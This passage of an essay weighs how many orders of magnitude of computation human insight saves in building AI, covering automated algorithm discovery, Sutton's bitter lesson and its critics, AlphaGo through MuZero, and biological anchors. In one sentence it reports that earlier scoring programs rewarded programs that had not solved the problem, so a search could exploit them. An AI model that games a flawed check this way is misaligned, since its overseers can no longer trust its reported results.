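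Twenty slots with eight options each allow about 10^18 networks, so picking out a particular one takes 60 bits of information. A search that finds improvements in 160 tests does not need all 60 bits. The language model had filled the slots with sensible parts, so the space must contain many good networks, or at least make it easy to get from one to a better one. The size of a search space is therefore a poor measure of how much search human ideas save, though it is much easier to calculate than the share of networks that are good.

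It is harder to tell whether a language model has discovered an algorithm or reproduced one from its training data. Jeong and colleagues hid the subject of seven of their tasks from the model. It could still see the data, but it identified the subject only once, when the data were chess positions. Its designs still did well, so it was not just looking up the published answer for each dataset, but it could still draw on everything it had learned about networks in general.

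Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Generation of Algorithm Discovery Tasks in Machine Learning*, argue that many benchmarks fail to separate research skill from memory, because models may have seen the tasks or their solutions in training. They also note that when one benchmark gave agents complete working programs to improve, the agents mostly adjusted settings such as the learning rate instead of inventing anything. Their generator, DiscoGen, can produce billions of different tasks and tests each algorithm on datasets the agent has not seen. Algorithms often did worse on these than on the datasets the agent had used to develop them.

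Language models can now also decide how to search. In earlier systems, a human-written procedure chose which past attempts the model saw. In *AgentDiscover*, Farahbakhsh, Sela and colleagues (2026) instead gave an agent a database of everything it had tried and let it plan its own search. Its programs would have won seven past programming contests against human entrants, and the system outperformed rivals with fixed search procedures at lower cost. Most of the tasks involved writing fast code or solving optimization problems, so the results don't show that the agent could invent a learning algorithm. The agent also relies on human search methods, since it learned the classical ones from its training text and can use, combine or drop them.

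People still decide what counts as success, and a search can exploit mistakes in that decision. Farahbakhsh and colleagues had to repair several scoring programs from earlier work after finding that these gave high scores to programs that had not solved the problem.

### Do people or searches invent learning algorithms?

In 2021 the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argued in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* that people, rather than an automated search, will design the learning algorithm behind artificial general intelligence (AGI). He was answering those who expect developers to run a search, as evolution did, until it produces a general intelligence whose workings they don't understand. He thought the genome was better compared to the code that engineers write. In this comparison, training a network corresponds to learning over a lifetime, and the engineers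 take evolution's place.

He argues partly from history. People who wanted to build flying machines studied birds and air flow rather than breeding machines over many generations. Humans invented every learning algorithm his readers had heard of, from convolutional networks to temporal-difference learning.

He also gave a reason to expect this to continue. Automated design works best for algorithms that need little computation to run and are too complicated for a person to write. A program that recognises trucks in photographs, for instance, takes a fraction of a second to test and has to contain many details about trucks. Learning algorithms suit automated design less well, because they may take weeks to test on a supercomputer and rest on a few simple principles that people can work out.

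One objection is that an automated search has already produced a learner. Training gave GPT-3 the ability to learn a new task from examples in its prompt, and nobody wrote the procedure it uses. Byrnes accepted in an update that this is learning in a sense, but doubted that this kind of learning was enough for AGI. He thought a general intelligence would have to keep changing itself as it works, so that what it learns in the first minutes of a problem helps it in the minutes that follow.

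Systems like AgentDiscover weaken this reply. The agent's weights stay fixed, but it records what it has tried and builds on those results for hours. It still needs considerable support. Its designers regularly restart it with an empty context, because a long context is expensive and tends to keep the agent following its earlier reasoning.

Byrnes also considered meta-learning, the automated search for learning methods. As far as he knew, it only adjusted parts of algorithms that people had designed, and any exceptions had not produced leading results. This was largely fair at the time, because AutoML-Zero had found backpropagation decades after people did, and DiscoRL's 2020 predecessor performed well below the best algorithms on Atari.

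DiscoRL has since made that part of the argument out of date. Its learning rule competes with the best human-designed ones, and researchers had to study the rule afterwards to see what its predictions meant. DiscoRL also limits the compute needed for testing by searching with small agents and then applying the rule to larger ones. This might not work for every idea. Since the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with scale, a search limited to small models could underrate a design that helps mainly in large ones.

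Byrnes was right that people would continue to do much of the design work. In every search described here, people chose the building blocks or the tasks, usually both, and the searches that reached the highest level had the most human knowledge built in. No automated search has yet gone from simple arithmetic to anything like a transformer. But Byrnes considered only human engineers and blind search, and language models are a third option. They work somewhat like engineers, using what engineers have written.

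## Does the bitter lesson show that built-in knowledge matters little?

The best-known argument against building human knowledge into AI is *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) by Richard Sutton, who developed temporal-difference learning. Sutton looked back over 70 years of AI research and concluded that general methods that make use of computation are the most effective in the end, "and by a large margin". If he is right, much of the saving from human insight may be temporary.

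### The argument

His short essay rests on four premises:

1. Computation keeps getting exponentially cheaper.
2. Researchers work as though the amount of computation were fixed, because a typical project ends before the growth matters. Building in what they know about the problem is then one of the few ways to do better.
3. Built-in knowledge helps at first, but the benefit levels off, and the knowledge can hold back later progress.
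4. Search and learning keep improving as computation grows.

Sutton concludes that breakthroughs eventually come from search and learning. He mostly uses "search" to mean a program looking through possible moves or plans while it runs, rather than the search for an AI design.

Cheaper computation alone does not show that built-in knowledge matters little. Suppose knowledge of chess makes a program as strong as a plain one with ten times the computation. If the price of computation halves every two years, the plain program will reach that strength in under seven years on the same budget. But the program with chess knowledge can use the cheaper computation too, and if its advantage stays at a factor of ten, it will always be ahead. The argument therefore depends on the third premise, that the advantage shrinks or turns into a handicap.

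Sutton gives three reasons to expect this. Building in knowledge takes time away from using more computation, researchers become attached to their approach, and the knowledge complicates a system in ways that make it harder to scale up. Only the last reason concerns the knowledge itself. He grants that the two approaches don't have to conflict, though he thinks they usually do.

### The historical cases

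In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, by searching enormous numbers of positions. Most computer-chess researchers had been trying to capture human understanding of the game, and according to Sutton they were dismayed that brute force won.

Deep Blue, however, only partly supports the lesson. Michael Nielsen, a scientist who describes himself as an outsider to the field, points out in his notes on the essay that Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions per second but judged them by roughly 8,000 features, many of which came from expert knowledge of chess. One feature, which was critical in the second game of the 1997 match, gave a rook partial credit for a line blocked by a pawn if that pawn might soon capture another pawn.

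Speech recognition has a similar history. In the 1970s the US defence research agency DARPA sponsored a competition in which some entrants built knowledge of words, speech sounds and the vocal tract into their systems. Others used hidden Markov models, which treat speech as a chain of unseen states and estimate how likely each state is to produce each sound. Harpy, the Carnegie Mellon system that met DARPA's targets in 1976, searched a network of possible sentences that encoded its designers' rules of grammar and pronunciation. Sutton says that the statistical methods won, but this fits the following decades better than the competition, as statistics and then deep learning took over the field.

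In computer vision, early researchers had their programs look for edges, for solid shapes called generalized cylinders, or for hand-designed features. Sutton writes that modern networks instead use only "convolution and certain kinds of invariances". Convolution is a large exception to leaving out built-in knowledge, since it saved perhaps two or three orders of magnitude of computation on small pictures. Sutton also lists space and symmetries among the things researchers should not build in, and convolution is an assumption about both.

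Sutton chose cases in which general methods had won. Nielsen gives an opposing example, factoring large whole numbers into primes, where human understanding has achieved far more than faster chips.

### From AlphaGo to MuZero

Go is the essay's strongest case, because DeepMind removed human knowledge from its programs step by step and published the results.

| Program | Knowledge from people | Training | Strength |
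|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo (2015) | 30 million positions from human games, hand-made features | About four weeks on 50 graphics chips | Beat the European champion 5–0 |
| AlphaGo Lee (2016) | The same kinds | Several months | Beat Lee Sedol, a leading professional, 4–1 |
| AlphaGo Zero (2017) | Rules and symmetries of Go | 3 days, or 40 days for a larger network | Beat AlphaGo Lee 100–0 after 3 days |
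| AlphaZero (2018) | Rules of each game | 9 hours for chess and 13 days for Go, on about 5,000 of Google's AI chips | Won 61% of games against AlphaGo Zero |
| MuZero (2019) | No rules to plan with | About 1,000 newer chips for each board game | Matched AlphaZero at chess and slightly exceeded it at Go |

The first AlphaGo learned to imitate human moves, improved by playing against itself, and used tree search to look ahead. AlphaGo Zero started from random play. Its network suggested moves and estimated who would win, and tree search used both to find better moves. The network then learned to predict those moves and the winner of the game.

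David Silver and his colleagues at DeepMind also trained the same kind of network on human games alone. It played better than the self-taught network at first, but the self-taught network overtook it within 24 hours, a very fast example of the pattern Sutton describes. The network trained on human games remained better at predicting professionals' moves.

AlphaGo Zero reached its strength with far more computation than the first AlphaGo used. In its 40-day run, it played 29 million games and evaluated 1,600 positions for each move. At 200 moves per game and about 3×10^10 FLOP per evaluation, it used roughly 3×10^23 FLOP, and the three-day run took about a tenth as much. The 50 chips that trained the first AlphaGo could have performed at most about 10^21 FLOP in four weeks. The programs differ too much in strength for a fair comparison, but the human games probably did save computation in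 reaching the first AlphaGo's lower level of play.

DeepMind's results also help to separate the effects of removing human knowledge and improving the design. An intermediate program, AlphaGo Master, had AlphaGo Zero's network design and learning method but kept the human games and hand-made features. Silver's team rated the programs on the Elo scale, on which a player with a 400-point lead is expected to score about ten times as much as the weaker player. AlphaGo Lee was rated 3,739, AlphaGo Master 4,858, and AlphaGo Zero 5,185 after its 40-day run. Improving the design while keeping the human knowledge therefore raised the rating by about 1,100 points. Removing the knowledge raised it by about another 330, though that gain could partly reflect a difference in how long the two programs trained.

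People devised much of the design that remained. AlphaGo Zero used a residual network, in which each block of layers adds its output to its input so that deep networks are easier to train. In tests with earlier networks, this added about 600 rating points compared with a plain convolutional network, and using a single network to both suggest moves and estimate the chance of winning added about 600 more. Without tree search, AlphaGo Zero's rating fell from 5,185 to 3,055, below that of the 2015 AlphaGo.

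Unlike AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero didn't use the board's symmetries, because chess lacks the symmetries of Go. It beat Stockfish, a leading chess program, by 155 wins to 6 in 1,000 games, although it examined only about 60,000 positions per second to Stockfish's 60 million. It had learned to judge positions better, which made up for examining a thousandth as many.

MuZero had to learn how its moves would change the game. Its designers still told it which moves were legal in the current position and who had won, and they kept the tree search and residual networks. The same method set new records across 57 Atari games, though each game needed its own training run.

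Knowledge of Go remained useful. In 2019 David Wu published KataGo, a program that learned by self-play with about 50 times less computation than comparable programs. He removed some of his improvements one at a time to measure what each contributed. Four that would work in other games together reduced the computation needed by a factor of about 3.6. Two that depended on Go, such as an input marking stones close to capture, reduced it by a factor of about 2.6. These totals may be too high because they multiply savings measured separately, but they suggest that domain knowledge still helped, though somewhat less than general ideas did.

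### Twenty years of computer vision papers

Sutton's evidence is a handful of stories. Yousefi and Collins (2024), in *Learning the Bitter Lesson*, looked for a broader pattern in the papers of CVPR, a major computer vision conference. They took 200 papers at random from each year between 2005 and 2024 and had three language models score each title and abstract from 0 to 10 on five aspects of the lesson, such as preferring learning to engineering.

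Scores for learning and for scaling with computation rose over the two decades, most sharply between 2015 and 2020, while the score for search stayed roughly flat. Papers that followed the lesson more closely also tended to receive more citations. Among papers from 2015, each extra point on the 50-point total was associated with about 15% more citations, and the total explained 17% of the variation. Among papers from 2011 and 2021, the relationship was not significant.

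This evidence shows what researchers adopted and cited, not what works. In most years from 2016 to 2021, papers with higher search scores received significantly fewer citations when the other scores were equal. If citations showed what works, that would count against search, which is half of Sutton's advice. Yousefi and Collins warn that the separate scores overlap too much for firm conclusions. Their scoring instructions listed deep learning as an example of learning, so a paper about a new hand-designed network could score well. No human experts checked the scores.

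One of the five aspects was a preference for fundamental principles over imitating the brain. The three models agreed little about it, and the essay contains little about neuroscience. The essay argues against building in "how we think we think", meaning people's beliefs about their own reasoning, which are a different kind of evidence from recordings of a cat's visual cortex.

### Where the human work went

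The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied within a week, in *A Better Lesson*, that AI had always needed a great deal of human ingenuity and that deep learning had only changed where people applied it. People design convolutional networks to recognise an object anywhere in the picture, and he thought that making a network learn this would take many orders of magnitude more computation. People also choose the architecture and training method for each problem, and they collect and label the examples.

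Brooks also thought that networks lacked human abilities such as colour constancy, which lets people see an object's true colour under different lighting. He gave the example of a network that mistook a stop sign with tape on it for a 45 mph speed limit sign. A person would know that stop signs are red. In his view, collecting enough images to teach a network this would take as much human work as building in a stage for colour.

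Sutton's best answer is that developers would never finish adding such stages. After fixing the problem with colour, they would have to deal with shadows, reflections and dirt, whereas a better learning method might help with all of these. Developers also rely less on a special design for each problem, since transformers now handle both text and images. The objection about examples has held up better, because somebody has to produce the data.

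*The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs* develops that objection for large language models (LLMs). A game program can generate as many games as it needs and learn the true result of each one, but text exists only because people wrote it, and its quality depends on why they wrote it. Generating more text with a model doesn't remove this dependence, since the model learned from human writing. Developers also choose training text by testing which selections raise scores on particular benchmarks, which resembles the old practice of studying examples and then writing rules by hand.

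This shows that language models are not a clear case of computation beating human knowledge. It doesn't refute Sutton's historical claim, which was about knowledge that researchers build into a program, and few researchers tried to write down what the text contains. But an estimate of how much search human insight saves should count the text as well as the architecture, because people learned most of what the text contains through their own trial and error.

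### When data is scarce

Max Welling, a machine-learning researcher in Amsterdam, replied to Sutton in April 2019 that the need for built-in knowledge depends on the amount of data. A model with weak assumptions can fit chance patterns in a small sample, so when data is scarce, human knowledge has to make up for what is missing.

Go is an extreme case of plentiful data, because a computer can simulate it perfectly. A hospital can't create more patients with a rare disease, and a self-driving car will meet situations that its training never covered. More computation is of limited use in such cases without more data or a good simulator.

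Some of the clearest examples of useful built-in knowledge come from physics. Nielsen quotes the physicist Kyle Cranmer as saying that some problems in particle physics are nearly hopeless for ordinary deep learning but become workable once researchers build in the symmetries of the equations. Danilo Rezende of DeepMind agreed, and thought the bitter lesson applies more where people's knowledge is weak or hard to express in mathematics. Unlike rules about good chess positions, which have exceptions, the symmetries are exact, so a network that obeys them excludes no correct answers.

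A defender of Sutton could say that data shortages are often temporary. A model can learn from a related subject with plenty of data, as Bachmann and colleagues' MLPs did. This works only if such a subject exists, which is probably true more often for photographs than for rare diseases.

### How long is the long run?

Nielsen objects that "ultimately" could mean five years or a hundred, so the essay doesn't tell a researcher what to do now. He guesses that in 1997 Deep Blue would have trounced a program built like AlphaZero. He offers no evidence, but a calculation supports his guess. The fastest computer of that year performed about 10^12 FLOP per second and would have taken about a thousand years to repeat AlphaGo Zero's three-day run. A chess program would have needed less computation, but even a hundredth as much would have taken about a decade.

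In 1997, chess knowledge saved computation that nobody could have run at the time, but twenty years later developers had little need for that saving. This is compatible with the bitter lesson, though a developer who has to deliver a system this year may care only that built-in knowledge can make up for computation that isn't yet available.

Brooks doubted that computing power would keep growing. He wrote that by some reports the doubling time for a single chip was stretching from one year to twenty. He also noted that the computers in a self-driving car used about 2,500 watts, compared with 20 for a human brain. So far the largest training runs have kept growing, and Grok 4 took over a thousand times as much computation as AlphaGo Zero's longer run. But much of that growth came from increased spending, which can't keep rising at the same rate indefinitely. If the growth in computation slows,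 built-in knowledge will stay useful for longer.

### Sutton on language models

Sutton disagrees with the many people in AI who took the essay as a case for training ever larger language models. In *Richard Sutton*, a podcast interview from September 2025, he told Dwarkesh Patel that such models use massive computation but are also a way of putting in lots of human knowledge. He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them, which would make language models another example of a method that relied on human knowledge and lost.

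Patel suggested that a model could start by imitating people and then learn from experience. Sutton answered that this is fine in principle but has always turned out badly in practice, because people get locked into the human-knowledge approach. AlphaGo Master is a partial counterexample. It began by imitating people, which may have made it weaker than it could have been, but it improved through self-play until it beat top professionals in 60 online games without a loss.

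Sutton also objected that language models have no goal, because predicting the next word doesn't change the world. When Patel mentioned models trained to solve mathematics problems, Sutton accepted that they can have the goal of finding a proof. But he considers mathematics closer to planning in a game, since the consequences of an assumption can be computed, while those of an action in the physical world have to be learned. That difference is real, but his concession limits the objection about goals to the first stage of training, and developers now put many models through reinforcement learning afterwards.

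In a lecture at MIT, reported in The Tech's *Richard Sutton talks vision for superintelligence in Dertouzos Lecture on May 13* (2026), Sutton described the agent he would build instead. Its initial design would contain nothing specific to the world. The agent would pick out features of its experience, set itself the problem of bringing each one about, learn how to do so, and learn to predict the results. He compared this to a baby playing with toys and thought the core design might fit on five pages of code. He can't yet show it working at scale, because neural networks still tend to forget old skills when they learn new ones.

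Sutton does not think computation alone will be enough. *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab* (Constantin, 2026) reports that when he left Keen Technologies in July 2026 to found Oak Lab, he called present deep-learning methods "weak and inefficient" and in need of "fundamentally new ideas". That month he also told reporters that Oak Lab was working on a more brain-like, distributed form of computing (金, 2026, *重磅｜对话强化学习之父萨顿*). He is therefore willing to take ideas from biology, as long as they concern how to learn or compute.

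He has also qualified the lesson, telling Patel that it was "an empirical observation about a particular period in history" and might not hold for the next 70 years. At MIT he predicted that future textbooks would allow for building in some good domain knowledge but give more weight to what an agent works out for itself.

### Knowledge of a subject and knowledge of how to learn

In his 2019 essay, Sutton argues against building in knowledge of a subject, such as which chess positions are strong or how the vocal tract shapes a vowel. He wants researchers to build in methods for discovering such things instead. Backpropagation, temporal-difference learning, tree search and the transformer are all human ideas, and someone could accept the whole essay and still believe that these ideas saved many orders of magnitude of computation. DiscoRL's learned rule suggests that a machine can improve on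 some of these methods too, but that is a separate claim from Sutton's.

The line between the two kinds of knowledge is not always clear, but one test is whether an idea would still help in a very different world. Temporal-difference learning should work wherever actions lead to rewards in some regular way. Convolution stops helping if someone shuffles the pixels of every image in the same way, so it contains very general knowledge about images. In a talk in Shanghai, Sutton described three-dimensional space and the laws of physics as the contents of one particular world (胡, 2026, *图灵奖得主理查德·萨顿*). That suggests he would now rather have an agent discover locality than start with it, even though his essay made an exception for convolution.

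### A head start, a better exponent or a ceiling

Whether a prior matters in the long run depends on how its benefit changes as computation grows. As a simple model, suppose a plain system's removable error is *C*^(−0.1), where *C* is training computation in some unit. The table gives the compute-equivalent gain from four priors that illustrate the main possibilities. A gain below 1 means that the prior does harm.

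| Computation used | Worth 100 extra units | Worth a factor of 10 | Exponent of 0.12 instead of 0.1 | Factor of 10, with a ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 101 | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| 100 | 2 | 10 | 2.5 | 10 |
| 10,000 | 1.01 | 10 | 6.3 | 1 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.0001 | 10 | 16 | 0.01 |

The prior in the second column replaces a fixed amount of training, so it soon makes almost no difference. A prior that always cuts the computation needed by nine-tenths accounts for a smaller and smaller share of all progress as computation grows, but it saves a company with a very large training budget more money than ever.

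A better scaling exponent becomes more valuable as computation grows. In the last column, the prior rules out the best answers, so the system never does better than a plain one with 10,000 units of computation. Below that level of performance, the prior saves computation. But with a million units, the system with the prior only matches a plain system that uses a hundredth as much.

The bitter lesson holds for priors that give a fixed head start or limit eventual performance, but not for those that make performance improve faster with scale. The transformer's growing advantage over the LSTM suggests that some human ideas do this, though that idea was mostly about how to learn. Exact symmetries in physics may be a case where domain knowledge does it too. Cranmer suspects that the extra data and computation needed without them grow exponentially, but he put a question mark after that word.

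To find out which kind a prior is, a researcher has to train systems with and without it at budgets spanning several orders of magnitude, and tune both equally well. A single comparison can't distinguish the four kinds. A ceiling is especially easy to miss because the prior looks like an ordinary saving until systems reach it. In DeepMind's test with human Go games, the network that imitated people was ahead at first, so an experimenter who stopped after a few hours would have recommended training on human games.

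## How many orders of magnitude does human insight plausibly save?

The experiments on convolution, transformers and learned update rules compare one human design with another, or with a search that people had already narrowed. None of them measures the whole gap between evolution's search and a modern training run. Estimating that gap takes arithmetic with very uncertain inputs, and a few people have tried parts of it.

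### Published guesses

*How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) estimates how fast a computer would have to be to repeat the evolution of nervous systems within a year. It assumes that 10^19 insects are alive at any time, each with the 100,000 neurons of a fruit fly, and multiplies by ten to allow for other animals, which gives 10^25 neurons. Simulating one neuron for one second takes about 1,000 FLOP with a very simple model, 1.2 million with a model that reproduces its electrical behaviour, and up to 10,000 times more than that with a model that treats its parts separately. To fit a billion years into one, the simulation also has to run a billion times faster than real time. The paper's estimate of the required speed is between 10^31 and 10^44 FLOP per second.

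A year has about 3×10^7 seconds, so this range corresponds to a total of 3×10^38 to 3×10^51 FLOP. Cotra's evolution anchor of 10^41 FLOP is towards the lower end. That lower end may be too low. The least compute-intensive kind of model they mention, which treats groups of neurons together, takes about 1 FLOP per neuron per second. This gives 10^34 FLOP per second rather than 10^31, and a total of 3×10^41 FLOP, which is close to Cotra's figure.

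Shulman and Bostrom thought that an engineer could do much better than evolution. Selection favours intelligence only when its benefits outweigh the energy it uses and the slower growth it brings, and when animals live long enough to use what they learn. Much selection acts on other traits, such as resistance to parasites. Evolution also keeps producing mutations that have always been lethal, and it can get stuck on designs that no small change improves. Avoiding this waste would probably save many orders of magnitude, but they found no good basis for a number and wrote that it could be "5 or 10 or 25".

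Most of that estimated saving requires no insight into how intelligence works. An engineer who doesn't know how a brain learns could still run an evolutionary search that tests candidates on reasoning puzzles, leaves out parasites and avoids repeating fatal mutations. A design insight such as temporal-difference learning reduces the search differently, by building part of the solution into the starting design.

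The largest guess, 25 orders of magnitude, also makes sense only if the starting figure is high enough. Subtracting it from Cotra's 10^41 FLOP leaves 10^16 FLOP, which is ten seconds of one human brain's activity. Subtracting it from 3×10^51 FLOP, the total for the most detailed neuron models, leaves 3×10^26 FLOP, about what the largest training runs use.

Cotra's report implies two smaller guesses, though she presented neither as the value of insight. According to *Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines*, she assumed that later ideas could cut the computation needed under the evolution anchor by at most five orders of magnitude from its 2020 level. Her genome anchor assumes that developers search for something as compact as the human genome, but use gradients (calculated directions of improvement) instead of random mutation. Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors* gives this anchor's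 median as 10^33 FLOP, eight orders of magnitude below the evolution anchor. That figure depends on an extrapolated scaling law and on the assumption that it takes years of experience to tell whether a change has helped.

A commenter on *Roodman's thoughts on biological anchors* pointed out that Cotra could have divided the evolution anchor by a factor for how much more efficient human-directed training is than evolution. Cotra instead kept the anchors as separate hypotheses, so her report contains no single estimate of that factor.

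### A ceiling for copying the brain

If a developer knew the design of the newborn human brain perfectly and only had to train a copy of it, the saving would be at most 17 orders of magnitude, the gap between the evolution anchor (10^41) and the lifetime anchor (10^24).

With Cotra's thousandfold allowance for algorithms worse than the brain's, the saving is 14 orders of magnitude. She then ruled out some very low amounts of computation. According to Epoch AI, this raised her median to 10^28 FLOP, which would lower the saving to 13 orders of magnitude.

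The ceiling depends on what counts as evolution's computation. *Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines* argues against counting only neurons, because an animal's brain, like its heart and gut, affects evolution only by changing how well the animal survives and reproduces. The post therefore counts atoms, each doing one calculation per second, and arrives at 10^70 calculations. However, the inputs it lists (10^28 atoms per person, 10^10 people, a factor of a million for other life and the surroundings, and 10^16 seconds) multiply to only 10^60. Even this lower figure would raise the ceiling from 17 orders of magnitude to 36.

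The extra 19 orders of magnitude are weak evidence about the value of insight, because a developer can test whether a candidate can reason without simulating its digestion atom by atom. But some simulation of bodies and surroundings may well be necessary, and Cotra's count includes none, so 10^41 could underestimate the compute needed for a full rerun of evolution.

Evolution may also have been lucky. Every intelligent species will find that it evolved, however unlikely that was, so our existence doesn't show that evolution usually produces intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom describe an extreme possibility in which intelligence evolves on only one in 10^1000 planets with life. In that case a rerun with 10^41 FLOP would almost certainly fail, and copying the brain would save far more than 17 orders of magnitude, because it wouldn't require repeating evolution's luck.

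They looked for evidence that avoids this problem, such as abilities that evolved independently in several lineages. How much this evidence shows depends on disputed questions about how to reason from one's own existence. They concluded that it rules out many specific accounts of why intelligence would be very hard to evolve, but on some assumptions not all of them. The ceiling of 17 orders of magnitude therefore assumes that Earth was not an extraordinary exception.

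### Training for one lifetime

In *Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”* (2021), Steven Byrnes considered what would follow from four assumptions he did not fully believe: human intelligence depends on a learning algorithm, the algorithm is fundamentally different from deep neural networks, people could understand it but don't yet, and they will eventually work it out.

On those assumptions, he thought it plausible that training a transformative model would cost less than $10 million. He also thought it plausible that developers would need less than ten years to go from understanding the algorithm to using it on an industrial scale. By "plausible" he meant a probability of more than about 25%. He expected one or two full-length training runs, along with many smaller experiments, to be enough.

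Byrnes argued that the brain's learning algorithm might need much less than the lifetime anchor's 10^24 FLOP. The anchor's rate of 10^15 FLOP per second is an estimate of the computation needed to simulate a brain, and simulating a machine usually takes more computation than doing the machine's task directly. A laptop can multiply two numbers in nanoseconds, but would take far longer if it had to simulate every transistor in a pocket calculator. Similarly, a ring of 30 neurons may produce a regular wave of activity that a programmer could write as a sine function in one line. If the same is true of the brain's learning algorithm, copying it could save more than 17 orders of magnitude.

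Cotra gave the lifetime anchor only 5% weight, partly because it fits badly with what she knew about deep networks. To become transformative with so little computation, a deep network would probably have to use a thousand to ten thousand times less computation per second of experience than the brain, and learn from feedback that arrives within about ten seconds. She thought it quite unlikely that human-designed architectures were so much more efficient than evolved ones. She also doubted that such quick feedback would be enough, because the most important abilities may show their value only over longer periods.

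Her other main reason for doubting the lifetime anchor was that, if it were right, some company would probably have trained a transformative model already. AlphaStar's training in 2019 used about 10^23 FLOP, and several companies could have paid for a run hundreds of times larger.

Byrnes answered that data about deep networks need not apply to a fundamentally different algorithm, and that no company can train one that nobody has discovered. These replies are fair given his assumptions, but they keep the computation needed for training low by placing all of the difficulty in research. The case shows how much computation a discovery could save, but doesn't estimate how much research the discovery would take.

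Byrnes also objected to part of Cotra's thousandfold allowance. She had supported it by comparing human technology with nature, and found that human products took roughly 1,000 to 100,000 times as much energy to make and 10 to 1,000 times as much to run. Byrnes thought this counted the same inefficiency twice. Simulating a brain at 10^15 FLOP per second would take about 200 kilowatts on the chips he considered, against 20 watts for the brain itself. Since that is already a loss of four orders of magnitude, he saw no sense in multiplying by another thousand because human products are generally inefficient. Cotra's figure of 10^15 also already included the conversion from neurons to computer operations.

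The argument that somebody would already have done it has become weaker since then. Developers have now trained models with hundreds of times the lifetime anchor's computation, and *Why is neuron count of human brain relevant to AI timelines?* notes that AI systems are near or above human level at many skills. This suggests that the computation in a thousand human lifetimes can produce substantial capabilities even without the brain's algorithm. It doesn't confirm Byrnes's scenario, because the models are deep neural networks and he assumed that a different algorithm would be necessary.

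### Whether a simpler design would do

Kokotajlo argues that a larger, simpler brain might have worked just as well, and the limits that the body sets are only one of his reasons why evolution made brains complicated instead. Refinements were also easy to find, since selection was testing millions of animals in every generation anyway. And brains needed inborn desires, because a capable animal without them might not have reproduced. Much of the brain's complexity may therefore determine what people want rather than how well they think.

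Suppose a simple network would suffice if it were ten times the size of a brain and trained for ten times as long. Training it would take roughly 100 times the computation of the lifetime anchor, or 10^26 FLOP. The largest training runs have already used more than that. On these numbers, developers could accept a design that needs two orders of magnitude more training computation and avoid most of the search for a better one.

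Kokotajlo doesn't think extra power makes every design work. Leonardo da Vinci's flying machine would have stayed on the ground even with an engine 100 times as strong. But someone with such an engine could have built a crude craft with a rotor on each side and a small propeller for steering.

This argument lowers the estimate of how much search insight saves. If crude designs work, a fairly short search would find one, and insight can't save more search than developers would have needed without it.

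Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning*, thought the comparison with aircraft fails. An aeroplane flies faster and farther than a bird, but it can't dive into water after a fish or swoop silently on a mouse. In his view, what people call general intelligence is a particular set of human abilities, and only a machine built on the brain's principles could match it closely. As one example, he wrote that artificial networks could not approach a four-year-old's command of language. Language models have since weakened that example, though his argument may still apply to the physical skills he mentioned, such as building a nest.

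### The length of the brain's description

How much a developer would have to copy depends partly on how much information it takes to describe the brain's design. Zador compared the information in the human genome with that in the brain's wiring. The genome can hold 750 megabytes, or about 6×10^9 bits. The brain has about 10^11 neurons with at least 1,000 connections each, and naming the target of one connection takes 37 bits. A complete wiring list would therefore take about 3.7×10^15 bits, roughly 600,000 times the genome's capacity.

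A worm with 302 neurons could inherit a list of all its connections, but the human genome is too small to list all of a person's. Zador calls this limit the genomic bottleneck. The genome has to contain rules for growing a brain instead, and such rules can be very short. For example, "Connect each neuron to its four nearest neighbours" describes a grid of any size, though a brain wired this way would not be very useful.

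Zador thinks the bottleneck may help. A short set of rules can't record every detail of an ancestor's life, so selection may favour rules that work in many situations. The lungfish genome is more than 40 times as large as the human genome, which suggests that ours could have grown if a longer description had been much better.

Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, tested the idea on artificial networks. They gave each unit in a large network a binary label. A much smaller "genomic" network took the labels of two units as input and calculated the weight of the connection between them, so it could generate all the large network's weights. They trained the large network briefly, adjusted the small one to reproduce the new weights, used the small one to generate a fresh large network, and repeated the cycle. The aim was to generate a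 large network that performed well before any training of its own.

| Task | Weights in the large network | Reduction in size | Accuracy before training | Accuracy of an ordinary network after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 636,010 | 322-fold | 94% | 98% |
| Handwritten digits | 636,010 | 1,038-fold | 79% | 98% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 1.4 million | 92-fold | 76% | 89% |

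An untrained network would get about 10% right on either task by guessing. In the video game BeamRider, performance stayed excellent up to about a 3,500-fold reduction. For a task in which a simulated cheetah learns to run, Shuvaev and colleagues reported their main results for only a 4.9-fold reduction.

The compressed networks started with higher accuracy but did not learn faster. On the CIFAR-10 photographs, their accuracy rose along the same curve as an ordinary network's, starting from a later point. The compressed description therefore saved the early part of training, a fixed head start that soon loses its importance as computation grows. Animals may also inherit better ways of learning, but this experiment did not produce any.

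The inherited ability carried over to some new tasks. Weights generated for the CIFAR-10 photographs helped a network learn to read house numbers, cutting training from about 20 passes through the data to one. A full copy of the trained weights helped just as much, although it contained 92 times as many numbers. But weights generated for handwritten digits slightly slowed learning to recognise clothes, perhaps because the network first had to unlearn the digits.

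Compressing a network also took more training than it saved for a single use. Compressing the digit network took about 80 passes of training data, while training an ordinary one took about 20. The procedure used gradients in both stages and passed on what each large network had learned, which genes can't do. The result shows that a short description can hold useful abilities, but not how much computation evolution or a blind search would need to find such a description.

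The human brain would need compression about 170 times stronger than the best result on BeamRider. That may be possible, since labels grow slowly as networks get larger, and a network of 10^11 units needs labels of only 37 binary digits. *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (2026) also points out that evolution can duplicate a useful module and adapt the copy to a new purpose, so a larger brain doesn't need an entirely new set of instructions.

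A description's length is a poor guide to how much search it takes to find it. Shulman and Bostrom cite a very rough estimate that between 10^30 and 10^40 creatures have ever lived. Testing 10^40 candidates at random is enough to find a specific string of about 133 bits, or 17 characters of ordinary text. The genome holds billions of bits, so evolution must have improved it step by step through selection.

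An idea that saves 17 orders of magnitude of random search contains about 56 bits, or seven characters of text. The same idea would save far less compared with a search that can improve step by step. The size of the genome limits how much a developer would have to copy, but it doesn't determine how much search the copying saves.

### What human research costs as a search

The lifetime anchor leaves out the research that leads to a design. We can measure that research in the same unit as evolution by counting the computation in researchers' brains.

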